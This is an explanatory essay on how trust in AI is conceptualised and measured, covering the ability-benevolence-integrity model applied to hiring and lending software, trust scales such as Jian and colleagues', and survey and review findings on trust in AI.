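Ferrario replies that the critics apply expectations from dealings between people to machines, and that they have to defend this choice, especially since philosophers disagree about what trust between people is. On his account, ethical considerations and human motives help explain how and why people trust, but they do not define trust. He still counts the familiar requirements of safety, fairness and transparency among the capabilities that make a system trustworthy.

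This reply deals with Bob's complaint fairly well, because a company wronged him, and an account of trust in machines can leave that to an account of trust in companies. It works less well for people who are affected by a system but do not use it. When a bank scores loan applications, the loan officer relies on the software, and the formula counts only the bank's gains, losses and monitoring costs. It leaves out the losses of applicants who are wrongly turned down. If the software is accurate overall but often wrong about a small minority, the officer might still rely on it appropriately by the usual measures, with little checking, and because of its real accuracy.

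Ferrario can count the bank's software as less trustworthy because it is unfair. But his reason for including fairness comes from the principles behind the European guidelines, not from what users need in order to rely on a system. He accepts that some philosophers will always want an account of trust in AI modelled on trust between people, and suggests that trust may matter less in dealings with AI than many had hoped. That may be true for Bob, who mainly needs to know when to believe a reading. The applicant wants to know whether the bank may use the software to judge her at all, and she would still want to know this even if the loan officer relied on it perfectly.

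## Ability, benevolence and integrity in organisational research

A loan applicant who learns that software scored her may worry that the software is inaccurate, that the bank doesn't care what happens to her, or that the bank doesn't follow the principles it advertises. Organisational researchers treat these as separate worries, about ability, benevolence and integrity respectively. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) built the leading model of trust around these three factors in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, and Everett and colleagues note that most psychological research on trust in AI still draws on it. The model concerns perceived trustworthiness, so it explains why people trust but not whether they are right to.

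### Trusting a colleague

Earlier researchers had conflated trust with its causes and with the actions that result from it, and Mayer and colleagues wanted to separate the three. They define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what someone else does. The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to her and is willing to depend on this whether or not she can monitor or control him.

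Suppose Priya runs a warehouse and has to appoint a shift supervisor. She has 200 applications and no time to read them, so she considers asking Tom, who works in another department, to pick the best ten. If he chooses badly, she will never meet the best candidates.

Before Priya knows anything about Tom, her trust in him depends on her *propensity to trust*, a general willingness to trust other people. Mayer and colleagues treat this as a fairly stable trait that varies with personality, upbringing and culture. As she gets to know him, she forms a view of three qualities:

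- *Ability* is skill at the task in hand. Tom may be a superb accountant and have no idea what a shift supervisor does all night.
- *Benevolence* is the extent to which she believes that he wants to do her good, apart from any profit to himself. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a younger colleague without having to and without reward.
- *Integrity* is her belief that he sticks to principles that she finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a man who always puts profit first is perfectly consistent.

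Mayer and colleagues identified ability, benevolence and integrity by comparing 23 earlier accounts, one of which listed ten conditions of trust. They also noticed a parallel in Aristotle, who thought a speaker's credibility depended on intelligence, character and goodwill.

Each quality can be present without the others. If Tom is able and honest but has no particular attachment to Priya, she may not want to tell him that the last supervisor was a disaster and that she had ignored the warnings. If he is devoted to her but knows nothing about warehouses, he could do damage. A serious lack of any one quality can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues do not specify how serious the lack must be. They expect integrity to matter most at the beginning, since Priya can ask others about Tom's honesty, and benevolence to matter more later, once she has seen how he treats her.

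Priya can be willing to rely on Tom without taking any risk. She takes a risk only when she hands over the applications and reads just his ten, which Mayer and colleagues call *risk-taking in relationship*. Whether she does so also depends on *perceived risk*, meaning what she thinks she could gain or lose for reasons unrelated to Tom. If her trust is greater than the perceived risk, she goes ahead. She might therefore let him choose candidates for a two-week vacancy but not for a permanent post, even though her opinion of him is the same in both cases.

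The outcome then changes her opinion of Tom. If the new supervisor is excellent, she thinks more highly of Tom. If the supervisor is hopeless, the effect depends on how she explains the failure. She may conclude that Tom can't judge supervisors and still trust him with the accounts, but if she finds out that the supervisor is Tom's cousin, she may stop trusting Tom with anything.

On Loi and colleagues' measure, planning to monitor someone more means trusting him less. Mayer and colleagues instead count monitoring as a way of taking less risk, which people can do for reasons other than lower trust. If company rules make Priya read all 200 applications anyway, she takes hardly any risk on Tom, but she may be just as willing to depend on him.

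### Trusting a hiring tool

Now suppose the company buys an AI tool that scores the applications and shows Priya the top ten. Her propensity to trust still matters at first, although the relevant disposition may now be her attitude to technology. Being trusting need not make her careless. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on machines that take over human tasks, describes an experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while less trusting participants caught 18.7 per cent.

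Priya can judge the tool's ability much as she judged Tom's, and with the same caution, since a tool that ranks engineers well may rank supervisors poorly. She can judge at least part of its integrity by asking whether it applies the criteria the vendor describes and whether she finds those criteria acceptable. Benevolence is much harder to judge, because it is not clear that the tool wants anything.

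The model may not apply to the tool at all, because the original definition by Mayer and colleagues restricts trust to a party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, that is, from a will of its own. On their account, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather. The meteorologists don't change this, because they forecast the weather but do not control it. The condition depends on the trustor's perception, so people who find it natural to say "I trust the AI", apparently because they think it can have good intentions, meet it even if they are wrong about the AI. If Priya regards the tool as an elaborate spreadsheet, she does not trust it in this sense. But she may still trust the vendor, who has a will and, unlike the meteorologists, largely controls what the product does.

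Priya can learn less from feedback than it seems, because she sees how the ten candidates the tool chose perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If the ten do reasonably well, her opinion of the tool will rise, even if it rejected better candidates. She can't see how the people Tom rejected would have performed either, but she can ask him why he passed someone over and judge his answer by what she knows of him.

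A company can check the hiring tool as often as it likes without causing the resentment that frequent checks might cause in Tom. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that employees under constant surveillance take it as a sign of distrust and may retaliate, which leads their supervisor to watch them even more closely.

The applicants also depend on the tool, and their position shows why trust should be distinguished from behaviour. Mayer and colleagues point out that people often cooperate without trust because they have no alternative. An applicant who uploads her CV because every warehouse in the area uses the same software has taken a risk, but perhaps without the willingness that trust requires. A vendor would therefore be wrong to count uploads as evidence of public trust.

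### Attitude or intention?

Lee and See define trust as the *attitude* that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. They wanted to explain why people rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

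Lee and See borrow a psychological theory from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They object to calling the intention "trust" because intentions also depend on other things, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill, and researchers would then be unable to separate the effects of these from those of trust.

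Priya might think highly of the tool and still not use it, because she believes she picks supervisors even better herself. On Lee and See's account, she trusts the tool, but her self-confidence outweighs her trust. On Mayer and colleagues' definition, her trust is low because she is not willing to depend on the tool, even though she rates its ability highly.

Mayer and colleagues insist that trust involves willingness because they want it to be more than prediction. An employee can confidently predict that her boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, and this makes her less willing to bring it. The example shows that trust is more than prediction, but not that it is an intention. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, and their account also fits the example, since the employee does not think her boss will help her achieve her goals.

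Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, try to reconcile the definitions. They observe that a driver may say she trusts her navigation system to find the best route and then stay on her usual road. They call her attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep the word "trust" for the intention she forms by weighing that attitude against perceived risk. This distinction is clear and easy to use in experiments, but it places trust after the weighing of risk. In the original model, a person already trusts to some degree before she compares her trust with the risk. If Priya uses the tool for the two-week vacancy but not for the permanent post, Mayer and colleagues can say that her trust is the same and the risk is different, whereas Wisniewski and colleagues have to say that she trusts the tool in one case and not in the other.

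The disagreement is mostly about words, but it affects how to interpret the research. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgments about as much after advice from either. These results seem contradictory if trust means whatever makes people follow advice, but less so if trust is an attitude and only one of several influences on behaviour.

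### From personal qualities to properties of a machine

Researchers have also replaced the three qualities with others that fit machines better. Lee and See use *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why somebody developed it). In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) propose *functionality*, *reliability* and *helpfulness*. The table lists them side by side, with a question Priya might ask about each quality.

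| Quality in a person | Lee and See | McKnight and colleagues | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: whether it reliably achieves the user's goals | Functionality: whether it has the features that the task needs | Do the people it recommends become good supervisors? |
| Integrity | Process: whether its algorithms suit the situation | Reliability: whether it consistently works properly | Does it treat the last application like the first? |
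| Benevolence | Purpose: whether people use it as its designers intended | Helpfulness: whether it gives users adequate help | Did anyone design it for hiring supervisors, and is there help when Priya gets stuck? |

McKnight and colleagues respond to the claim that people trust only people by arguing that trust often concerns skill more than good intentions. Nearly every brain surgeon tries to operate well, but not all of them can, so a patient mainly trusts a surgeon's competence. If competence is enough in that case, they argue, people can trust a technology's competence too. The example does not quite support this conclusion. The patient can concentrate on the surgeon's skill because he takes her good intentions for granted, and he would start thinking about them if he heard that she had harmed patients for money.

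The new properties resemble the old ones less the further one moves down the table. Performance and functionality are close to ability. Reliability is a poor substitute for integrity, because a tool that marks down women in every application is entirely reliable. Helpfulness preserves even less of benevolence, because McKnight and colleagues deliberately remove any suggestion of caring. A good help menu is helpful in this sense, but it doesn't provide the concern that people miss in an uncaring colleague.

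Purpose keeps more of the original idea, since it concerns why the machine was built. But benevolence is directed at a particular person, and a designer's purpose may serve someone else. If a vendor designs a hiring tool to find people who will accept low wages, knowing that it is used as intended may reassure the employer but should worry applicants.

Lee and See's version improves on a list of properties by describing how people reason from one kind of information to another. Someone who sees that a machine performs well may infer that its process is sound, and someone who knows its purpose can guess how it will perform. Trust tends to be sturdier when it rests on several kinds of information. If Priya knows only that the tool has done well so far, a single terrible recommendation may make her stop trusting it altogether. If she also knows that it gives great weight to years of experience,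 she can see why it chose a man who has thirty years in the trade but often shouts at people, and she can watch for similar cases.

McKnight and colleagues add some influences from outside the machine. One is *structural assurance*, the belief that things will go well because guarantees, contracts, support or other safeguards are in place. For example, a refund clause may make Priya more willing to try the tool, even though it does not make the tool better at choosing supervisors.

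Both vocabularies remain in use. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, distinguish "human-like" measures of trust in technology from "system-like" ones and note that earlier research had found both to influence important outcomes. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) includes a questionnaire with a human-like measure, which asks people whether an AI assistant has their best interests in mind.

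### Does benevolence matter beyond performance?

Everett and colleagues report that performance is a key predictor of trust in AI, and that trust falls quickly when an algorithm makes mistakes, especially on tasks that people consider easy. If people trusted machines only for their performance, researchers could drop benevolence and integrity and avoid the difficulty they raise.

According to Everett and colleagues, meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that trust in AI depends both on performance and on whether people see a system as following rules benevolently. They give the example of autonomous weapons. Better sensors could make these weapons more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Better performance would not remove that objection and might strengthen it.

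These findings support keeping the moral qualities in the model, but they don't establish how much each one adds. A user who is delighted with a tool may rate it highly on everything, so her rating of its benevolence would partly reflect its performance. An experiment could separate the two by giving people equally accurate hiring tools and telling some that the vendor designed the tool to find overlooked talent, and others that the vendor designed it to keep wages down.

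Pooled results also depend on what the original studies counted as trust. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer (the same Mayer as in the 1995 model) criticise a meta-analysis of 65 articles by Kaplan and colleagues for defining trust as a kind of reliance. People may rely on a system for other reasons, such as having no alternative. They also point out that the definition requires only that the trustee not harm the trustor. A neutral trustee could meet that requirement without the wish to help that benevolence involves.

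Some influences on trust do not fit any of the three qualities. Drawing on Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's 2020 review of empirical research on trust in AI, Singh and Mayer observe that people trust AI more when it is tangible, as a robot or a vehicle is. Having a body is not evidence of ability, benevolence or integrity. It may lead people to perceive more of these qualities, in which case the model can accommodate it, or it may affect their feelings directly. Everett and colleagues mention that some researchers distinguish *cognitive* trust, which rests on evidence of what the trustee can do, from *affective* trust, which is an emotional response. Singh and Mayer wonder whether the effect of tangibility extends to devices that people are hardly aware of, such as pacemakers. A hiring tool in a company's personnel software has no body, and many applicants may not know it is there.

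### Whose benevolence is it?

Roger Mayer also co-wrote *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (2025) with Krueger, Riedl and twelve others. They argue that AI systems lack intentions, emotions and moral agency, so benevolence and integrity are not intrinsic to AI, and that people bring them about through design, ethical programming and regulation. They add that it is unclear whether people who judge an AI system's trustworthiness are judging the system, the company behind it or both.

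Suppose two employers buy the same hiring tool, which estimates how long each applicant is likely to stay. One uses the estimates to offer better hours to people who might leave. The other uses them to reject women who seem likely to have children. Only the first employer wishes the applicants well, but both use the same software, so the benevolence cannot be in the software.

If a well-meaning employer switches to a tool that, unknown to her, gives low scores to anyone with a career gap, applicants fare worse even though nobody's intentions have changed. In the 1995 model, this is a failure of ability, like that of the devoted colleague who knows nothing about warehouses. A hiring tool that people call benevolent is therefore best understood as a competent tool used by someone who wishes applicants well. A chatbot with a steady disposition to take account of its user's interests might be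 different, but most hiring tools have no such disposition.

Everett and colleagues can accept this and keep the idea of moral trust in AI, because their psychological definition requires only that people treat the system as a moral agent. But while a false belief that a tool is kind may predict very well who uses the tool, it doesn't help someone decide whether she should use it.

People seem to form views of both the product and its maker. *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Renner, Lins and colleagues, 2021) measured these views separately in an online survey of 432 people about self-driving cars. It found that participants transferred trust from familiar cars and AI technology to self-driving cars, and from the companies behind those familiar products to the providers of self-driving cars. A survey of this kind can't easily prove that trust moved from one thing to another,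 because people who are trusting in general tend to rate all of them highly. But the study supports asking about the maker and the machine separately, as one would expect if benevolence applies to only one of them.

### A scorecard for AI in an organisation

Singh and Mayer reach a similar conclusion and build on it. They argue that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness apart from the organisation that uses it, so they treat the two together as the trustee. Benevolence then depends on how well the two together take people's interests into account, and integrity on how well they respect legal and social norms. Singh and Mayer consider this extension of the model legitimate because its creators intended it to apply to groups and organisations as well as individuals.

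They also adjust the idea of benevolence. A mortgage applicant usually has no personal relationship with her bank, let alone with its software, so she can hardly expect a mentor's affection. Singh and Mayer instead ask whether the system serves her interests and those of people like her, an idea that Mayer and others had tested in a study of trust in the US federal government.

Their scorecard pairs each of the three qualities with each of four concerns that the US National Science Foundation had named but not defined: fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In the scorecard, "fairness" means how outcomes are distributed, for example between ethnic groups, and "ethics" means favouring those who deserve it. The table shortens their questions about a system that helps a bank decide on mortgages.

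| | Fairness | Ethics | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Does it have the data and programming to decide equitably? | Can it consider an applicant's personal situation? | Does it gather what it needs to justify decisions to regulators? | Can it reveal its criteria in a way people understand? |
| Benevolence | Does it learn to help people like me? | Does it look for mitigating circumstances, such as a reason for missed payments? | Does it correct problems that come to light? | Does what it reveals help me to succeed next time? |
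| Integrity | Does it measure fairness honestly, without shifting the criteria? | Does it avoid using what I volunteered against me? | Are its justifications true? | Does it reveal its decision-making clearly and completely? |

The grid improves on a bare list because it separates the different things that a word such as "transparency" covers. For example, a bank may be able to explain a refusal, and do so truthfully, but in a way that is of no use to the applicant. A list with a single entry for transparency would not show that the explanation was useless.

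Singh and Mayer's mortgage example also shows why benevolence and integrity need separate rows in the scorecard. If the system favours married applicants, a married couple who disapprove of discrimination against single people could consider it benevolent towards the two of them but lacking in integrity. Different people can therefore score the same system differently, so the scorecard has to specify whose assessment it records.

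The scorecard has some weaknesses. Although Singh and Mayer insist that the organisation is part of the trustee, most of their questions are about what "the AI" does. A bank that answered them literally might examine its software and overlook the manager who sets its targets. The questions are also about facts, while the 1995 model is about perceptions, so a good score would not show that applicants trust the bank. This matters little in a tool for assessing trustworthiness, but it means that evidence for the model does not automatically support the scorecard.

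Scoring is the greatest difficulty. Singh and Mayer suggest measuring trustworthiness by adding up the answers along rows or columns, but they observe that the qualities interact. If a system exists to catch people breaking a rule, those who fear it will trust it less as its ability grows. They ask whether prisoners would follow a robot out of a burning building as readily as library visitors would, and whether a more sophisticated robot might worry the prisoners more. A sum counts greater ability as an improvement in every case. It also lets a high ability score make up for a complete lack of benevolence, though Mayer and colleagues argued in 1995 that a lack of any one quality can undermine trust.

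### Does the model justify the requirements lists?

Ability, benevolence and integrity could provide a theoretical basis for the lists of requirements. If people trust those in whom they perceive these qualities, one might say that a system deserves trust when it really has them, and that a requirement belongs on a list when it contributes to one of them. Krueger and colleagues place safety, accuracy and robustness under ability, privacy and fairness under benevolence, and explainability and accountability under integrity. Low cost contributes to none of the three, so the model explains why it is missing from the lists.

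This sorting is open to doubt. Mayer and colleagues placed fairness under integrity in 1995, and the married couple's objection to unfairness that benefits them suggests that this was right. Integrity is also a problematic category because it requires principles that are acceptable *to the trustor*. An employer who thinks that women make bad supervisors might see integrity in a biased hiring tool. As psychology, the model correctly describes whom she would trust, but it cannot explain why a public requirement of fairness has to hold whether or not she likes it.

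Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey (2022), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, look for a more general foundation. They object that each discipline has studied the parts of trust that suit its methods. Computer scientists, for example, concentrate on explainability and privacy, and economists on games with money. Their Foundational Trust Framework treats trust as a matter of interaction between systems, and they define a system as anything with at least two elements that are all connected, directly or indirectly. They develop the framework from the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that people trust because the world is too complicated to understand. Without some such trust, people could hardly get out of bed in the morning, let alone board an aeroplane without knowing how its engines work or who inspected them.

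This approach is good at revealing the people, decisions and data that shape a machine. Lukyanenko and colleagues give the example of IBM's Watson, which engineers trained on hypothetical cancer patients instead of real ones. Specialists found that it made unsafe recommendations, including a drug that could worsen severe bleeding, and the MD Anderson clinic abandoned it after spending $62 million. Under the 1995 model, this would count as a lack of ability. Someone who thinks in terms of systems would also ask how the engineers came to use invented patients and why nobody stopped them. Priya could ask similar questions about the past appointments her hiring tool learned from.

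Because the framework is so general, its starting points barely distinguish trust from mere expectation. The weather is a system on this definition, and Luhmann, as Lukyanenko and colleagues read him, understood trust broadly as confidence in one's own expectations. A farmer who expects rain would then trust the weather, and Kant's neighbours, who expected him to take his daily walk, would have trusted him to do so. Mayer and colleagues cite a different passage, in which Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence. His example of confidence is someone who leaves home each morning without considering whether to carry a weapon, while trust involves choosing to act although others may disappoint her.

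For a hiring tool, the 1995 model is more useful because it gives Priya and the applicants three specific things to look for. Lukyanenko and colleagues widen the search to the people, data and institutions around the tool, where any benevolence would have to be. Neither account provides an argument about fairness, which an applicant would need to judge whether the tool should count a career gap against her.

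## How people's trust in AI is measured

Researchers have measured trust in AI by asking people how good a system is at its task, asking whether they trust it, and observing whether they check its work. These measures can give different results, so two studies of "trust in AI" may not have measured the same thing. For example, suppose Priya has 200 applications for a supervisor job and a hiring tool shows her the ten it rates best. She might say that the tool is good at picking supervisors and that she trusts it, but still read the other 190.

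Everett and colleagues distinguish between perceived trustworthiness, trust as a stated attitude, and trusting behaviour. Questionnaires tend to mix the first two, because many include questions about both whether a chatbot is reliable and whether the respondent trusts it. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers should separate these two completely, since judging that something will do its job well can itself be a form of trust. Behaviour is easier to distinguish from the other two, although it is harder to interpret.

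| Method | What Priya does | What else could explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates statements such as "The tool is reliable" | She likes the vendor and rates everything highly |
| Direct question | Answers "Do you trust it?" | She takes "trust" to mean "find useful" |
| Advice-taking | Ranks the candidates, sees the tool's ranking, ranks them again | She was unsure and would have followed anyone |
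| Delegation | Picks the supervisor herself or leaves it to the tool | She wants something to blame if it goes wrong |
| Trust game | Sends the tool money, some of which it may return | She is generous |

Researchers often discuss advice-taking as persuasion rather than trust. Delegation is especially hard to interpret when people benefit from not making the decision themselves. Everett and colleagues cite a die-rolling experiment in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could hand the decision to an opaque algorithm. The participants may have chosen the algorithm because it let them deny responsibility, rather than because they thought well of it.

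The trust game comes from experimental economics. In a common version, the experimenter gives one player £10, and she can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the second player decides how much to return. If she sends £6, he holds £18 and could keep it all. The amount she sends measures her trust, and the amount he returns measures his trustworthiness. To measure people's trust in AI, some researchers have put an AI system in the second player's place.

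The game works between people because the second player is tempted to keep the money. An AI system is unlikely to value money as people do, as Everett and colleagues point out, so it faces no such temptation. Priya's £6 would then reflect her guess about how somebody had programmed the system, or her opinion of whoever keeps the £18. The game also leaves out ability, since returning £9 takes no skill, whereas people's trust in AI depends heavily on whether it performs well. It would be more informative to let Priya stake the £6 on the tool's answer to a question she cannot check herself.

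### The trust in automation scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire, the trust in automation scale, in 2000. They asked university students how closely various words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems. They then grouped the results into 12 factors and built the scale from those. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) notes that Jian, Bisantz and Drury did not validate the scale, meaning they did not test whether it measures trust in automation.

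Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the ratings for these five, so that a 6 counts as a 2, and combine all 12 into one score. The statements cover both performance ("The system is reliable") and morality ("The system has integrity"), so people with quite different opinions can get the same score.

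Suppose Anna and Ben have both used the shopping assistant on a shop's website. The table shows invented answers to four of the twelve statements.

| Statement | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The system is reliable | 7 | 2 |
| The system is dependable | 6 | 2 |
| The system has integrity | 2 | 7 |
| The system is deceptive | 6, counted as 2 | 2, counted as 6 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

Anna thinks the assistant knows the stock perfectly but steers her towards whatever the shop wants to get rid of. Ben thinks it is honest but useless. The shop would have to do different things to win each of them over, but the total score doesn't show this.

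A single total can still be useful. If a shop only wants to know whether trust rose after an update, the total may be enough. Using it to compare different systems is riskier, because a scale that always gives performance and morality the same weight will suit some systems better than others. Everett and colleagues report a preprint on 20 AI systems in which ratings of performance were the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and ratings of morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

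### Trust and distrust

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, such as that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The bad car approached a crossing and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system".

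If the scale measures a single attitude, people who agree strongly with the positive statements should disagree about as strongly with the negative ones. Jian and colleagues had found a correlation between trust and distrust of about −0.95, where −1 would make them perfect opposites. Scharowski and colleagues found only −0.70. A statistical model with one underlying attitude fitted their participants' answers badly, and a model with separate attitudes of trust and distrust fitted better, but still not closely. The two-attitude model scored 0.103 on a standard index of misfit, compared with 0.157 for the single-attitude model, and the researchers wanted a score below 0.06.

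One recommendation is that researchers average ratings of the seven positive statements and the five negative ones separately. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have no basis for trust or distrust and so score low on both. Someone who has seen one write good poems but fail to find accurate scientific literature may score high on both. A combined score could place both people near the middle.

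The average scores for the four videos make the distinction look less important.

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car does not seem to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

In every row, the trust and distrust scores add up to about 7, so comparing the videos on either score alone would be nearly as informative as using both. Measuring trust and distrust separately matters more for individuals, whose two scores were less closely linked.

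The scale seems to measure something other than danger. Participants rated the risk at 89 out of 100 in the video of the bad car and 46 in the video of the bad chatbot, yet they trusted the two about equally little. This fits the organisational model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which separates trust from perceived risk.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the split between trust and distrust may come from the wording, because all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. Mixing the two has produced misleading results in questionnaires about websites. But they argue that theory supports the split, since trust and distrust should go with different emotions. In their data, positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust.

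But this pattern could arise simply because some people give high ratings to almost anything. They would score high on trust, distrust, good feelings and bad feelings alike, which would weaken the negative correlations and strengthen the positive ones, much as in the results. An experiment that replaced "deceptive" with "honest" and "harmful" with "harmless" would help show whether this is the cause.

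Separate scores also don't solve the problem of Anna and Ben. In the invented example, Anna averages 5 on the three positive statements and gives 6 to the negative one. A customer who found the assistant fairly reliable, dependable and upright, and gave each a 5, would get the same two scores if he also gave "deceptive" a 6.

### Scales made for AI and language models

Newer questionnaires often measure performance and morality separately. Everett and colleagues describe a 16-item measure by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that scores a system separately on reliability, capability, sincerity and ethicality. On this measure, Anna would score high on reliability and low on sincerity, and Ben the reverse. A 30-item scale for trust in AI has separate scores for ability, integrity, transparency, lack of bias, general trust and the respondent's vigilance.

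Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues developed an eight-item scale for language models in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* and tested it on 752 users in the United Kingdom, whose average age was about 29. Respondents think of the model they mainly use and judge its truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. The items come from TrustLLM, a framework that researchers built to test the models themselves, so users judge much the same properties that engineers examine with benchmarks.

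The eight answers varied together closely enough to be combined into a single score. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency, was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. The scale also worked the same way for men and women. These are good results, but a test can be consistently wrong, so consistency is only part of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

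Such close agreement between the eight items is also odd. A user can catch a chatbot in a mistake, but she can hardly observe how it treats other groups of people, where her data goes or whether its maker complies with the law. She may be answering those questions from a general impression, perhaps one based on how helpful the chatbot has been recently. The scale would still be a fair measure of *perceived* trustworthiness, which is all that Yankouskaya and colleagues intend it to be, but it would be a mistake to treat her privacy rating as an informed opinion on privacy.

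Other scales for language models divide trust differently. The Trust-In-LLMs Index, which Yankouskaya and colleagues mention, has one score for how close people feel to a model and another for how much they rely on it. The variety of scales creates some confusion. Yankouskaya and colleagues list the trust in automation scale and the Trust between People and Automation scale as two related measures, but both are names for the same scale by Jian and colleagues. Research on trust in AI often uses one name for different things and different names for the same thing, which psychologists call the "jingle-jangle fallacy."

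### What 24 years of studies measured

To map this research, Benk and colleagues searched five databases for English-language studies published from 2000 to 2023 and found 15,144 records. Two investigators screened the titles and abstracts, then read 1,478 articles in full and kept 1,156. To be included, a study had to measure real people's trust in an AI system. The review excluded studies that measured only reliance or trust in the organisation behind the system.

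The team then used bibliometric data, such as citations and keywords, to trace where the research came from and what it built on. About 58 per cent of the articles came from technical fields such as computer science and robotics, and 80.5 per cent came from countries of the Global North. The team also read 128 of the most cited articles closely, taking five to ten from each discipline so that the larger fields would not dominate.

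Of these 128 articles, 56 measured trust in AI without deriving hypotheses from a theory or relating their results to one. Only six explicitly based hypotheses about trust in AI on a theory of trust. Most of the articles (108) reported a single study, and 88 measured trust only once. Standard questionnaires appeared in 74 articles, but they came from 51 different sources. The scale by Jian and colleagues was the most common, with 17 uses.

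"Why Should I Trust You?", the most cited article, introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions, in 2016. It does not define trust. It asked people questions such as "would you trust this model prediction?" or counted which of several models they chose, but someone can prefer the better of two models while trusting neither. A study of automated cars adapted its questions from research on online shopping. Another study, of software that recommends spa resorts, measured trust partly by whether people worried about the use of their data, which sounds more like a question about privacy.

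Benk and colleagues conclude that the field is still mostly exploratory after more than two decades. They accept exploration, which takes few resources and can reveal what is worth studying, but criticize researchers for seldom going on to test an explanation. For example, a team may find that people trust a chatbot more when it has a human name, and stop there. A second study could check whether the name makes the chatbot seem kinder or more competent, and a third whether the effect lasts through a month of use.

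Highly cited articles tend to be older, so the close reading may miss recent improvements. But *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, a 2026 review, found much the same in finance. Researchers there define trust inconsistently and mostly run surveys, while experiments and studies that follow people over time are rare.

### When words and behaviour part

Many studies have found that some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. Everett and colleagues suggest that anxiety about new technology and high perceived risk may be two reasons for this.

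The opposite also happens. In the cross-cultural study of moral advice, people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but were influenced about equally by both. The questionnaire and the judgements, each taken alone, would lead to conflicting conclusions about whether people resist moral advice from machines.

One explanation is that people can take an argument seriously without trusting its source. If a chatbot points out that a white lie would leave a friend worse off, the point is as good as it would be from a priest. This explanation is incomplete, because Everett and colleagues cite other work in which AI advice persuaded people even when it came without good reasons. The two measures may also differ because a question about trust makes people think of machines in general, while a piece of advice makes them think of the problem in front of them.

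Behaviour has causes other than trust, as Lee and See argued, so it should not be treated as a truer measure of trust than people's answers to questions. A study that includes both measures can detect when only one of them changes, as in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

### Surveys across countries

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, but they usually rely on a few short questions. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. Everett and colleagues report that almost half were willing to trust AI overall, and that people trusted AI in health care more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports from the same survey that 53 per cent of employees trust AI for work and 58 per cent use it at work at least semi-regularly.

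The survey asked whether people rely on AI output to inform decisions and whether they are comfortable giving AI tools the information the tools need. It therefore measured trust partly as reliance. People who base decisions on AI at work must also use it, so India and Nigeria unsurprisingly rank at the top for both trust and use in Stanford HAI's data.

The newest global results in the AI Index on attitudes to AI in general come from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. It asked people whether they agreed with statements about AI:

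- 55 per cent agreed that they trust AI "to not discriminate or show bias toward any group of people".
- 59 per cent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent in 2024.
- 52 per cent agreed that such products make them nervous, up from 50 per cent.

The two figures add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of respondents must have agreed both that the benefits are greater and that AI makes them nervous. A single question about trust would not have shown that some people hold both views.

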